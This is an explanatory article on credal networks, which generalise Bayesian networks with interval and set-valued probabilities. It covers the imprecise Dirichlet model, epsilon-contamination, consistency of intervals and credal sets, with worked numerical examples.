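# Credal networks: Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities in place of single numbers

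## Bayesian networks and the demand for exact probabilities

A credal network is a model for reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once when some of their probabilities are not known exactly. It grew out of the Bayesian network, which pairs a diagram of arrows between variables with a table of exact probabilities for each variable. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, describe credal networks as a generalisation of Bayesian networks that allows for imprecision in the probability values. A credal network keeps the diagram, but where a Bayesian network has one number, say a 40 per cent chance that a patient has a disease, it may have a range, say 30 to 50 per cent, and its answers are ranges too. Researchers have used credal networks in machine learning, engineering and medical diagnosis.

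### What a Bayesian network contains

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, which assessed the chance that the Soviet Union or its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, draw a simplified version of its reasoning as a graph with eight true-or-false variables: the assassination of Tito (the Yugoslav leader), a coup or revolt, a change of regime, a Soviet decision to invade, a military build-up, a propaganda campaign, an attack, and an invasion. Arrows, which stand for direct influence, run from assassination and coup to regime change, from regime change to the decision, from the decision to propaganda and attack, and from attack and build-up to invasion.

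An arrow runs from a parent variable to its child. A variable's descendants are all the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forward. All other variables in the graph, except the variable itself, are its non-descendants; De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, counts the parents among these. The graph must be acyclic, which means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

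Each variable then needs a conditional probability table. The table has one row for every combination of the parents' values, and each row is a mass function, which assigns one probability to each value of the variable so that the probabilities sum to one. Attack has a single parent, so its table has two rows, one for a Soviet decision to invade and one for no such decision. Invasion has two parents and needs four rows, while Assassination has no parents and needs one row.

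The Markov condition links the tables. *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) defines it as requiring that every variable be independent of its "nondescendants nonparents given its parents". In the Yugoslavia example, once someone knows whether the Kremlin has decided to invade, news about propaganda does not change the probability of an attack. Propaganda bears on that probability only as evidence about the decision. A modeller who thinks the propaganda itself could provoke an attack would need to add an arrow from propaganda to attack.

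The Markov condition gives the product formula for the joint distribution, which is the list of probabilities for every complete combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | π₁) × P(x₂ | π₂) × … × P(xₙ | πₙ)

Here xᵢ is the value of the i-th variable and πᵢ the values of its parents. To derive the formula, we number the variables so that parents always come before their children. Any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all the earlier ones. With this numbering, the earlier variables are all non-descendants, so by the Markov condition each variable need only be conditional on its parents. These conditional probabilities are the entries in the tables, so the tables determine exactly one joint distribution.

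Eight true-or-false variables have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a full joint distribution over them needs 255 separate numbers. If the military build-up, like the propaganda, depends on the decision alone, the network needs only eighteen. Those eighteen are enough in principle to calculate any probability involving the variables, such as the probability of an invasion given a build-up but no increase in propaganda. One adds up the joint probabilities of all the combinations that fit both the evidence and the event, then divides by the total for all the combinations that fit the evidence.

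But all eighteen probabilities must be specified, each as a definite number. The product formula can't be evaluated if a cell is blank or contains "somewhere around a third".

### A small network worked through

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples*, give an example small enough to do by hand. There are three variables, H, G and Q, each with two states. H is a parent of G, and both H and G are parents of Q. Small letters stand for the states, so that h means that H is true. The probabilities that matter are these:

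- P(h) = 0.4
- P(g | h) = 0.3 and P(g | not h) = 0.2
- P(q | g, h) = 0.5 and P(q | g, not h) = 0.6

Suppose one observes g and q and wants the probability of h. Only two complete combinations fit the observation, and the product formula gives the probability of each.

| Combination | Product | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| h, g, q | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.060 |
| not h, g, q | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.072 |

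So P(h | g, q) = 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.072), or about 0.45. The evidence raises the probability of h only a little, from 0.40, because g is more likely if h holds but q is more likely if it does not. Together, g and q have probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if h holds and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it does not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.25, which raises the odds of h from 2:3 to 5:6.

(In this graph an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the Markov condition removes nothing and the network needs seven numbers, as many as the full joint distribution would. The economy appears only when arrows are missing.)

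Now loosen one number. Yang and colleagues go on to let P(h) lie anywhere in [0.3, 0.5], while everything else stays exact. Write p for P(h). The answer becomes a function of p:

P(h | g, q) = 0.15p / (0.15p + 0.12(1 − p))

This increases with p, so the ends of the range for p give the ends of the range for the answer. At p = 0.3 it is 0.045 / 0.129, about 0.35. At p = 0.5 it is 0.075 / 0.135, about 0.56. The network now gives the interval [0.35, 0.56] instead of 0.45.

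With the exact figure of 0.4, h was less likely than not. With the interval, it could be either more or less likely than not, because the answer passes one half when p reaches 4/9, or about 0.44, which is well inside the permitted range. Two people who started at 0.40 and 0.46 would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and the same tables. The interval reveals this possible disagreement, which a single figure of 0.45 would hide, but it leaves open whether h is more likely than not.

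### Two reasons why a number may be missing

De Bock calls it "sometimes unrealistic" to demand exact values for all the local probabilities, and Mauá and Cozman add that so many exact estimates may be undesirable as well as hard to get. Two different situations motivate these objections, and an interval means something different in each.

In one of them the data are scarce. Analysts usually fill the tables by counting cases, and when cases are few they need something to supplement the counts. The standard supplement is a prior, a distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities that the analyst fixes before seeing any data. With the common Dirichlet prior, the estimate for an outcome is

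(n₁ + a₁) / (n + s)

where n₁ is the number of times the outcome has occurred, n is the number of observations, a₁ is the weight that the prior puts on the outcome, and s is the total weight of the prior over all outcomes. If n is zero the estimate is simply a₁/s, and the prior has decided everything.

Two analysts might both use a total weight of 1, with one assigning 0.1 of it to the failure of a component and the other assigning 0.9. After two trials with one failure, the first analyst's estimate is 1.1/3, about 0.37, and the second's is 1.9/3, about 0.63. Each estimate still mostly reflects the analyst's starting value. After a hundred trials with fifty failures, the estimates are 0.496 and 0.504, and the difference is negligible.

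A network makes this shortage worse because every row of every table needs its own data. Yang and colleagues give the example of power lines, where the overall failure rate may be easy to estimate from long records, but the rate under one particular set of conditions has to be estimated from very few failures. They use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which turns counts into probability intervals by considering all Dirichlet priors of a fixed total weight at once. The width of each interval reflects the uncertainty left by the data and shrinks as the counts grow.

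In the other situation, several people each have a number, and the numbers differ. The stock example is the estimate on Yugoslavia. Its conclusion, reproduced in the CIA's declassified paper *YUGOSLAVIA*, was that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which presided over the drafting of such texts. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, whose staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. The lowest had about 20 to 80 in mind and the highest 80 to 20.

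Cozman and Mauá write this as 0.2 ≤ P(attack) ≤ 0.8, and later summarize the experts as able to assert only that the probability lay in that range. Kent's account does not quite support this, because no member of the Board asserted the range. Each had odds in mind, and the range describes the spread among them. A panel that jointly believes "between 0.2 and 0.8, and we cannot do better" needs more evidence, whereas one whose members hold 0.2, 0.65 and 0.8 might begin by comparing notes. Kent was most troubled that colleagues who had worked over the text together had failed to do so.

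The two situations can occur together. According to the CIA paper, the estimators could not tell whether the Kremlin had made up its mind, and people can more easily disagree when evidence is thin. In May 1951 a follow-up estimate reported further military preparations in the satellite states and kept the phrase "serious possibility", with added emphasis. Because the phrase came without a number, readers could not tell whether the probability had changed, or by how much.

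Kent wanted estimators to quote odds, but he ended up proposing ranges, with a separate category for cases where no number could be given. His first chart, drawn up with his colleague Max Foster, matched eleven phrases to eleven sets of odds. They gave it up, partly because inexact intelligence could not justify such sharp distinctions. The second chart had five bands, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. For important matters where the evidence supported no odds, Kent wanted estimators to use the word "possible" with no adjective in front of it.

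### Three levels of change

If a probability table may contain a range, the rest of the model must change too. Yang and colleagues identify three levels at which Bayesian and credal networks differ.

1. **The outcome.** In a Bayesian network each outcome of a variable has a single probability. In a credal network it can have a probability interval, such as [0.3, 0.5] for h.
2. **The variable.** In a Bayesian network each variable has one mass function for each combination of its parents' values. In a credal network it has a set of them, and the convex hull of that set (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is the credal set.
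3. **The network.** A Bayesian network defines one joint distribution. A credal network defines a set of joint distributions, and the convex hull of that set is the network's strong extension.

In the small example, the interval for h is [0.3, 0.5], so the interval for "not h" is [0.5, 0.7]. The two probabilities must sum to one, so 0.3 goes with 0.7 and 0.5 goes with 0.5. The permitted pairs form the credal set for H. Multiplying each pair through the exact tables for G and Q gives one joint distribution, and so one ordinary Bayesian network. Across these networks, the probability of the combination h, g, q rises from 0.045 to 0.075 as that of not h, g, q falls from 0.084 to 0.060, so no network has both at their highest. Two separate intervals would not show this dependence, which is why the joint level needs a set of whole distributions.

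### Where credal networks came from

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers argued over how a machine should handle uncertainty, and a common complaint against probability was that it demanded exact numbers. In *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints*, a 1990 conference paper that went online much later, van der Gaag (2013) reports that many in the field thought probability theory could be used only with a fully specified joint distribution and was therefore unsuitable for AI systems. Van der Gaag replied that probability intervals can express incomplete information, and gave a method for computing them from a partial specification and statements of independence.

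Mauá and Cozman trace credal networks to the same years. They cite a 1990 paper by M. T. Lamata and Serafín Moral on dependence graphs with upper and lower probabilities, and *An Axiomatic Framework for Propagating Uncertainty in Directed Acyclic Networks* by Cano, Delgado and Moral (1993). Cano and colleagues examined the networks that Judea Pearl had set out in a 1988 book and found that little of the machinery depended on probabilities being single numbers. They worked with abstract "valuations", which are any mathematical representations of a piece of information, and with two operations: combining two valuations into one, and reducing a valuation to fewer variables. They proved from six axioms about these operations that one valuation for each variable given its parents determines exactly one valuation for the whole graph. The result covers any calculus that satisfies the axioms. When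 the valuations are convex sets of probabilities, the valuation for the whole graph is also a set.

A second motive came from the existence of several rival ways of representing uncertainty, including Dempster-Shafer theory and possibility theory. According to Mauá and Cozman, researchers realized that a general theory of imprecise probability could unify many of them. Credal networks gave that theory a practical modelling tool.

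Cano and Moral (1999), in *A Review of Propagation Algorithms for Imprecise Probabilities*, describe someone who trusts the graph of a Bayesian network but does not know its conditional probabilities precisely. Cozman (2000), in *Credal networks*, presented what the abstract calls a "complete theory" of structures that combine convex sets of probability measures with directed acyclic graphs, aiming to match the flexibility of standard Bayesian networks. Cozman had earlier used the name "Quasi-Bayesian network" for one version of the idea. More than one version was possible because the Markov condition is stated in terms of independence, and De Bock notes that there is no agreement on what independence means for sets of distributions.

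## First level: an interval for each outcome

A modeller who cannot settle on one mass function for a variable can often rule some out. The smallest probability that the remaining mass functions give to an event A is its lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. When A is a single outcome of the variable, the range from one to the other is its probability interval. A mass function that makes A as unlikely as possible makes "not A" as likely as possible, so

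upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A)

and anyone who has stated a lower probability for every event has stated the upper ones too. The definition leaves open what the numbers mean and where a modeller should get them.

### Two readings of the bounds

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* explains the bounds through betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the Soviet Union attacks Yugoslavia and nothing otherwise. In standard Bayesian theory, everyone has a fair price for the ticket, which is their probability of an attack, and they buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. De Cooman and Zaffalon object in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that a person with little information may have no real preference between buying and selling at some prices, so a forced choice would be arbitrary. They follow Walley in allowing two prices. With a lower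 probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.8, a person buys the ticket for anything under 20p, sells it for anything over 80p, and does neither in between.

The other reading, known as the Bayesian sensitivity analysis interpretation, assumes that an exact probability exists but that the modeller doesn't know it, perhaps for lack of time or resources. The bounds enclose the unknown number, and a conclusion is safe only if it holds for every value between them. De Bock adopts this interpretation for credal networks because it stays close to how people usually read Bayesian networks, but he points out that the mathematical results hold on either reading. De Cooman and Zaffalon refuse to assume that an exact probability exists, though many of their results are compatible with that assumption.

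For most calculations the choice makes no difference. It does matter in a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone who maximises expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no exact probability produces both. If the interval for blue, [0, 2/3], merely encloses an exact probability that the person has failed to identify, one of the two choices must be a mistake. If there is no exact probability behind the interval, both choices can be reasonable: each avoids the bet whose odds are unknown. (Some economists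 have a duller explanation, which is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it.)

Neither reading quite fits the Board of National Estimates, whose members each had definite odds in mind. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 still has a betting meaning for the Board as a group. Every member would have bought the ticket for less than 20p and sold it for more than 80p, but they would have disagreed at any price in between.

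### Complete ignorance: [0, 1] or one half

An interval of [0, 1] is vacuous, since it rules nothing out. The traditional way to express ignorance about a yes-or-no question is to give each answer a probability of one half. The encyclopedia compares the two approaches using a pair of coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. With single probabilities, both coins get 0.5 for heads, despite the difference in evidence. With intervals, the tested coin gets something close to 0.5 and the untested one gets [0, 1].

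Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference appears when the coins are tossed again. If an analyst uses a Dirichlet prior with a weight of 1 on each side of the coin, a head on the next toss moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.505 for the tested coin and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the other. So a single distribution can record how much evidence there is through the way its estimates respond to new evidence. According to the encyclopedia, this is true but doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, because the two bets still have the same expected value today.

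A more damaging problem for the even split is that it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) makes this objection to uniform priors. Suppose someone is about to draw a marble from an unknown bag. If they list the outcomes as "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if they list them as "red", "blue" and "any other colour", it is one third, even though the bag is the same. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a sack, and one has to give the probability that toothpaste comes next. It is hard to see how one would divide the possibilities evenly here. The vacuous interval is the same however one lists the outcomes.

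The interval from 0 to 1 is also useless as a guide to action, because a person who holds it will take neither side of any bet at any odds. It is acceptable as a starting point only if data can narrow it, which they cannot do if the modeller admits every conceivable prior.

### From counts to intervals

Walley (1996) introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model for the bag of marbles, in a version where the observer doesn't know which colours are possible.

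Let θᵢ be the unknown chance of outcome i. A Dirichlet prior has a density proportional to the product of the terms

θᵢ^(s·tᵢ − 1)

where s is the total weight and tᵢ is the share of it that goes to outcome i. The model fixes s and admits all positive shares that sum to one. Each tᵢ is also the prior's estimate of θᵢ. If outcome i occurs nᵢ times in n observations, the data multiply the density by the product of the terms θᵢ^nᵢ. The exponents add up, giving another Dirichlet distribution in which outcome i has weight nᵢ + s·tᵢ. The mean of θᵢ is now

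(nᵢ + s·tᵢ) / (n + s)

which is the formula for a single prior from the previous section, with aᵢ = s·tᵢ. It increases with tᵢ. As tᵢ approaches 0 it falls towards nᵢ/(n + s), and as tᵢ approaches 1 it rises towards (nᵢ + s)/(n + s). The probability interval for outcome i is therefore

[nᵢ / (n + s), (nᵢ + s) / (n + s)]

We can think of s as a number of extra, unseen observations. The lower bound is the frequency of i if none of them are i, and the upper bound is its frequency if all of them are. Before any data arrive, the interval is [0, 1] for any value of s. After n observations, its width is s/(n + s), and it always contains the observed frequency nᵢ/n.

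The table shows three samples in which a quarter of the trials succeed. The single-prior column uses a weight of 1 on success and 1 on failure, and the intervals use s = 2.

| Successes | Trials | Single prior | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 | [0.17, 0.50] | 0.33 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.26 | [0.24, 0.29] | 0.05 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 | [0.249, 0.254] | 0.005 |

In a network, the interval's width varies from one table row to another. Yang and colleagues had records of 40 power-line failures, but only seven occurred at temperatures between 4 and 26°C, five of them in rain. With s = 1, the interval for rain, given a failure at those temperatures, is [0.63, 0.75]. The interval for a heavily loaded line is narrower, [0.44, 0.46], because it uses all 40 failures.

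Walley's main argument for the model was the invariance principle that inferences should not depend on the list of outcomes used to describe the data. In one of his examples, a red marble comes up in one of six draws. A uniform prior puts the probability that the next marble is red at 2/8 if the outcomes are "red" and "other", at 2/9 if the list has three colours, and at 2/16 if it has ten. The model's interval with s = 2 is [1/8, 3/8] in every case, because the number of outcomes does not appear in the formula.

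Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, argue against this invariance because finer categories leave less information about each category, so the intervals should widen. They also collect complaints about the numbers themselves. After a single red marble, the lower probability that the next one is red is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. That seems high for someone who claimed to know nothing one draw earlier. The interval for a colour not yet seen is [0, s/(n + s)] whether the first six marbles were all blue or were six different colours, although most people would expect a new colour much sooner in the second case.

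An alternative to the imprecise Dirichlet model places the outcomes, here colours, on an imaginary wheel of fortune with one segment for each colour, and assumes nothing about how many colours there are. A colour seen once in six draws gets the interval [0, 2/6], and its lower bound stays at zero until it is drawn again. This method is more cautious but has fewer uses, because it predicts only future observations, whereas the imprecise Dirichlet model also covers the underlying chances and can include prior judgements.

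### How large should s be?

Everything in the model except s comes from the data. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, and *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains the reasons for choosing a smaller or larger value. If s is close to zero, one red marble makes the observer nearly certain that every marble is red. If s is very large, the interval stays near [0, 1] even after many draws. The intervals nest, so the one for s = 2 always contains the one for s = 1. The interval shrinks to half its starting width after s observations.

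Bernard's test is whether the interval is wide enough to include the answers of other respectable methods. One argument for s of at least 1 uses an example with eight successes in ten trials and the hypothesis that the chance of success is no more than one half. A conventional significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the chance were exactly one half. The p-value depends on whether the experimenter had planned to stop after ten trials, after eight successes or after two failures, and on whether "extreme" includes the observed result itself. The possible values run from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or 0.011 to 0.055, a range that includes the usual threshold of 0.05. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives the hypothesis a lower probability of exactly 11/1024 and an upper probability of exactly 56/1024, so its interval includes all of these p-values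 and doesn't depend on the experimenter's plans.

The argument for s = 2 comes from variables with many values. To estimate the mean of a quantity on a numerical scale, an analyst might want a prior under which every mean is equally likely. Bernard shows that this prior puts a weight of 1 on each end of the scale and almost nothing between, so only a model with s of at least 2 includes it. But the same reasoning could also justify a much larger s. A uniform prior over all mass functions for a variable with a hundred values has a total weight of 100, and a model with s = 100 would learn very slowly. Bernard excludes that prior, arguing that it behaves badly when there are many values. The case for s = 2 therefore depends on a judgement about which priors the model should include, and Bernard lists a principled upper limit for s among the open problems. Yang and colleagues chose s = 1 because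 their variables had only two or three states.

Another approach is to choose s so that the first observation removes half of the imprecision. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) calls this a frequent choice. This rule gives s = 1 for the probability of the next outcome. That paper, however, is about the probability that a value from one population will be no larger than a value from another. After one observation from each, the interval's width is (s² + 2s)/(s + 1)², and setting this to one half gives s ≈ 0.41. The rule therefore gives different values of s for different questions, although it seems to set a fixed level of caution.

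Engineers who have prior information may want a larger s. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with several components failing from one shared cause, finds that s = 2 makes the estimate change too quickly when an event has not yet occurred. Suppose an expert puts the chance of such a failure at 0.05, and ten trials then pass without one. This is weak evidence against the expert's estimate, since at that chance it would happen 60 per cent of the time. Yet with s = 2 the estimate drops to 0.1/12, or 0.008, a sixth of what it was. With s = 20 it would drop only to 0.033. This doesn't contradict Bernard, whose arguments concern an observer with no prior opinion. For such an observer, the choice of s also matters less once data accumulate. With 10 successes in 40 trials, moving from s = 2 to s = 1 changes the interval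 only from [0.24, 0.29] to [0.24, 0.27].

### Why it is not a confidence interval

It would be a mistake to read an interval computed from data, such as [0.24, 0.29], as the range in which the true chance probably lies, although it looks like a margin of error. A 95 per cent confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a procedure that captures the true chance in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples. After ten trials with no failures, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives [0, 1/11], or about [0, 0.09], while the exact two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is [0, 0.31]. A component that fails one time in five has an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten trials without failing. The confidence interval includes its failure chance of 0.2, but the imprecise Dirichlet interval excludes it.

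Each prior leads to a distribution for the unknown chance, and the formula keeps only the mean of that distribution, so the interval is a range of means. It measures how far the choice of prior can move the estimate, but does not account for the possibility that the sample was unrepresentative.

As the sample grows, the imprecise Dirichlet interval narrows faster than the exact confidence interval, because its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. For 25 successes in 100 trials, the imprecise Dirichlet interval with s = 1 is [0.248, 0.257], while the exact confidence interval is about [0.17, 0.35]. If the true chance is 0.25, the first interval contains it only when the sample has exactly 25 successes, which happens in about 9% of samples.

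Yang and colleagues state that their approach yields "much tighter and more reasonable" intervals than two existing methods. Their interval is a range of means, whereas both existing methods produce confidence intervals. A range of means would be narrower than a 95 per cent confidence interval even if both were flawless, and its formula also makes it converge faster. A fair comparison would use the 95 per cent credible interval in their appendix, which reflects both the spread of the distributions and the choice of prior. For no failures in ten trials, its formula gives [0, 0.31], the same as the exact confidence interval.

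Their other criticisms are stronger. One existing method approximates the number of failures by a distribution with no upper limit, and it allowed failure probabilities above 1 for the first three observations. The other could not produce an interval until both outcomes had occurred. But both faults come from the approximations, and the exact confidence interval has neither.

The right interval depends on the question. For a bet on the next trial, only the mean matters, so the imprecise Dirichlet interval is the right one. Questions about the underlying chance need a different interval. Bernard considers a hundred trials in which an event never occurs. With s = 1, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is at most 0.01, but the probability that its underlying chance exceeds one in a thousand can be anything from 0 to 0.905, depending on the prior. The interval for the next outcome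 can therefore be narrow even when we know almost nothing about whether the underlying chance exceeds that threshold, which an engineer might care about more.

### Scarce data and conflicting data

Counts also don't record where the observations came from. Suppose two laboratories each test 100 components, and one finds 20 failures and the other 80. Pooling the results gives 100 failures in 200 tests, and with s = 2 the interval is [0.495, 0.505]. This interval is very narrow and far from the failure rates the two laboratories observed, 0.2 and 0.8. A single laboratory with 100 failures in 200 tests would have produced the same interval.

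Applying the model to each laboratory separately gives intervals of about [0.20, 0.22] and [0.78, 0.80]. These are far apart, so the conflict is obvious. The range that spans both is about [0.20, 0.80].

Which of these to use depends on why the laboratories differ, and that can't be determined from the totals. If one laboratory has faulty equipment and nobody knows which, the spanning range is appropriate. If they tested components from two factories, the network needs a variable for the factory, and then each row of the table has its own narrow interval. If the next component is equally likely to come from either factory and nobody can tell which, the pooled figure of about one half is correct.

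With the spanning range, a reader who sees only [0.20, 0.80] can't tell whether it rests on 200 observations or hardly any. Its width is 0.6, and the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 produces an interval that wide after between one and two observations. Walley's book tentatively proposed using an interval's width to measure the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this because an interval can stay wide even when evidence is plentiful, and gives a similar case in which two equally reliable witnesses report that a coin is biased in opposite directions.

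An extended version of the model does reflect one kind of conflict, between expert opinion and data. The 2013 paper on common-cause failures lets experts put limits on the prior, and reports that imprecision grows when the observed frequency falls outside them. The effect is easy to reproduce if s may vary as well. Suppose the experts expect a frequency between 0.2 and 0.3, and s can be anything from 2 to 20. Ten failures in 40 trials would agree with them and give the interval [0.23, 0.27], while 30 failures in 40 would not, and would give the wider interval [0.57, 0.73]. A large s keeps the estimate close to the experts' range and a small s lets it follow the data, so disagreement between the two widens the interval. This works only because the experts' opinion and the data enter the formula separately, so it can't reveal a conflict between two data sets that someone has already added together.

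### Widening a known mass function

Often there are no counts at all, only a mass function from an expert or an existing model that the modeller trusts up to a point. Epsilon-contamination turns it into intervals. The modeller picks a number ε between 0 and 1 and, in the definition given by Rocchi, Stella and de Campos (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*, admits every mass function r that satisfies

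r(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × p(x) for every value x

where p is the original. Each admitted mass function keeps a share 1 − ε of the original and may put the remaining ε wherever it likes, so the interval for x is

[(1 − ε) × p(x), (1 − ε) × p(x) + ε]

With ε = 0.1, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become [0.54, 0.64], [0.27, 0.37] and [0.09, 0.19]. Every interval has width ε, which is large relative to the probability of a rare event. An outcome with probability 0.001 gets an upper probability of about 0.101, roughly a hundred times as large. A modeller who trusts an expert on common outcomes and wants to allow for a small error on a rare one would do better to set the rare outcome's interval by hand.

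For these intervals, the imprecise Dirichlet model is a special case of contamination. Its bounds come from contaminating the observed frequencies with ε = s/(n + s), which is about 0.048 for 10 successes in 40 trials and s = 2. This ε shrinks as the data accumulate, whereas in ordinary contamination the analyst has to choose ε, and the method gives no guidance on how.

Rocchi and colleagues start from a Bayesian network learned from private records, such as a hospital's, and publish a credal network in its place. The intervals make it harder for an attacker to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. In this unusual use of intervals, the publisher knows the exact probabilities but hides them from everyone else.

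### Intervals that fit together

Intervals derived from counts or by contamination are always consistent with one another. Intervals that a modeller writes down one outcome at a time can be inconsistent in two ways.

The more serious failure is a sure loss. A list of intervals avoids sure loss if at least one mass function satisfies all of them, which requires that the lower bounds sum to no more than 1 and the upper bounds to no less than 1. Suppose a fault has exactly one of three causes, and an expert gives them lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. On the betting reading, the expert will pay just under 50p, 40p and 30p for tickets that each pay £1 if the corresponding cause is the true one. The tickets cost almost £1.20 in total and exactly one pays out, so the expert loses nearly 20p whatever the cause was. With a single event, the same failure occurs when the lower probability is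 above the upper one. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) explains that the person then buys at a high price, sells the same thing at a low one, and is certain to lose the difference.

Intervals can avoid sure loss and still contain values that no admitted mass function attains. They are reachable if each bound of each interval belongs to some mass function that respects all the others. To check the upper bound of an outcome, add it to the lower bounds of all the other outcomes; the total must not exceed 1. To check its lower bound, add it to the upper bounds of the others; the total must be at least 1. Take these three intervals:

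- A: [0.1, 0.7]
- B: [0.3, 0.4]
- C: [0.2, 0.4]

The lower bounds sum to 0.6 and the upper bounds to 1.5, so there is no sure loss. But B and C together have probability at least 0.5, so A cannot reach its upper bound of 0.7. They also have probability at most 0.8, so A cannot fall to its lower bound of 0.1. The interval for A should be [0.2, 0.5]. This correction excludes no mass function that the original intervals allowed, and it makes all three intervals reachable.

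An unreachable bound does not make anyone certain to lose money. On the betting interpretation, the expert's prices for B and C already imply that the expert would pay up to 20p for a ticket on A, more than the stated 10p. The error can do more harm in a calculation, because a program that takes 0.7 as the upper probability of A without checking B and C reports a higher risk than any admitted mass function gives.

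## Second level: a set of mass functions for each variable

An analyst has to check the bounds on A against those on B and C because the probabilities of the three outcomes must sum to one. The second level of a credal network builds in this constraint by giving each variable a credal set, which is a set of mass functions that each sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which attributes the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, suggests thinking of the set as a committee. Each mass function is one member's opinion, and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

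In a network, each row of each table has its own credal set, so Attack in the Yugoslavia example would have two.

### Convexity and extreme points

A mixture of mass functions is a weighted average of them. For example, an even mixture of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is (0.35, 0.4, 0.25). A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and taking the convex hull adds any that are missing. An extreme point is a member that is not a mixture of other members. If a convex credal set is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, it consists of all mixtures of its extreme points. Mauá and Cozman report that most of the literature has assumed closed and convex sets since the mid-1990s, although independence gives some reason to doubt convexity.

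For a variable with three outcomes, each mass function can be drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle of height 1, with each corner labelled with an outcome. The probability of an outcome is the point's distance from the side opposite that outcome's corner. The three distances always add up to the triangle's height, so the probabilities sum to one. At a corner, that corner's outcome is certain, and at the centre, each outcome has probability one third. A mixture of two mass functions lies on the straight line between them, so a convex credal set has no dents or holes. An exact mass function is a single point, and the vacuous credal set is the whole triangle.

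Suppose an engineer has inspected eight pumps and found one failed, three worn and four sound. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives these intervals for the next pump:

- failed: [0.1, 0.3]
- worn: [0.3, 0.5]
- sound: [0.4, 0.6]

The lower bounds add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Giving all of it to one outcome produces an extreme point.

| Outcome that gets the 0.2 | Failed | Worn | Sound |
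|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Worn | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every other member of the credal set divides the 0.2 among the outcomes. In the drawing, the set is a copy of the large triangle, one fifth as high, with the observed frequencies (0.125, 0.375, 0.5) inside it. After 98 inspections, it would be one fiftieth as high.

Suppose that a failed pump costs £100, a worn one £20 and a sound one £10. Each mass function gives an expected cost, and the smallest and largest of these are the lower and upper expectation. The expected cost changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the triangle, so its minimum and maximum always occur at extreme points, and the engineer needs to check only three. The expected costs there are £40, £24 and £22, so the lower expectation is £22 and the upper is £40. Multiplying each cost by the lower or upper bound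 on its probability and adding the results would give a wider range, £20 to £46, but the £46 uses probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

If a variable has two outcomes, a single interval completely describes any closed convex credal set, because the mass function has only one free number and the triangle shrinks to a line segment. All eight variables in the Yugoslavia network have two outcomes. With a third outcome, the probability of one outcome no longer determines the other two, and intervals on the individual probabilities can't describe every closed convex credal set.

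### From intervals to extreme points

Yang and colleagues' rule for finding the extreme mass functions, "combining the endpoints of the probability intervals", does not work in general. It works for their own example, the two-valued variable H. It also works for the pumps, because each extreme point has one outcome at its upper bound and the others at their lower bounds.

Suppose three outcomes each have the probability interval [0.2, 0.5]. Taking one endpoint from each interval gives a sum of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5, but never 1, so no combination of endpoints is a mass function. The extreme points of the credal set are the six orderings of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), where 0.3 is the probability left over when one outcome is at its lower bound and another is at its upper bound.

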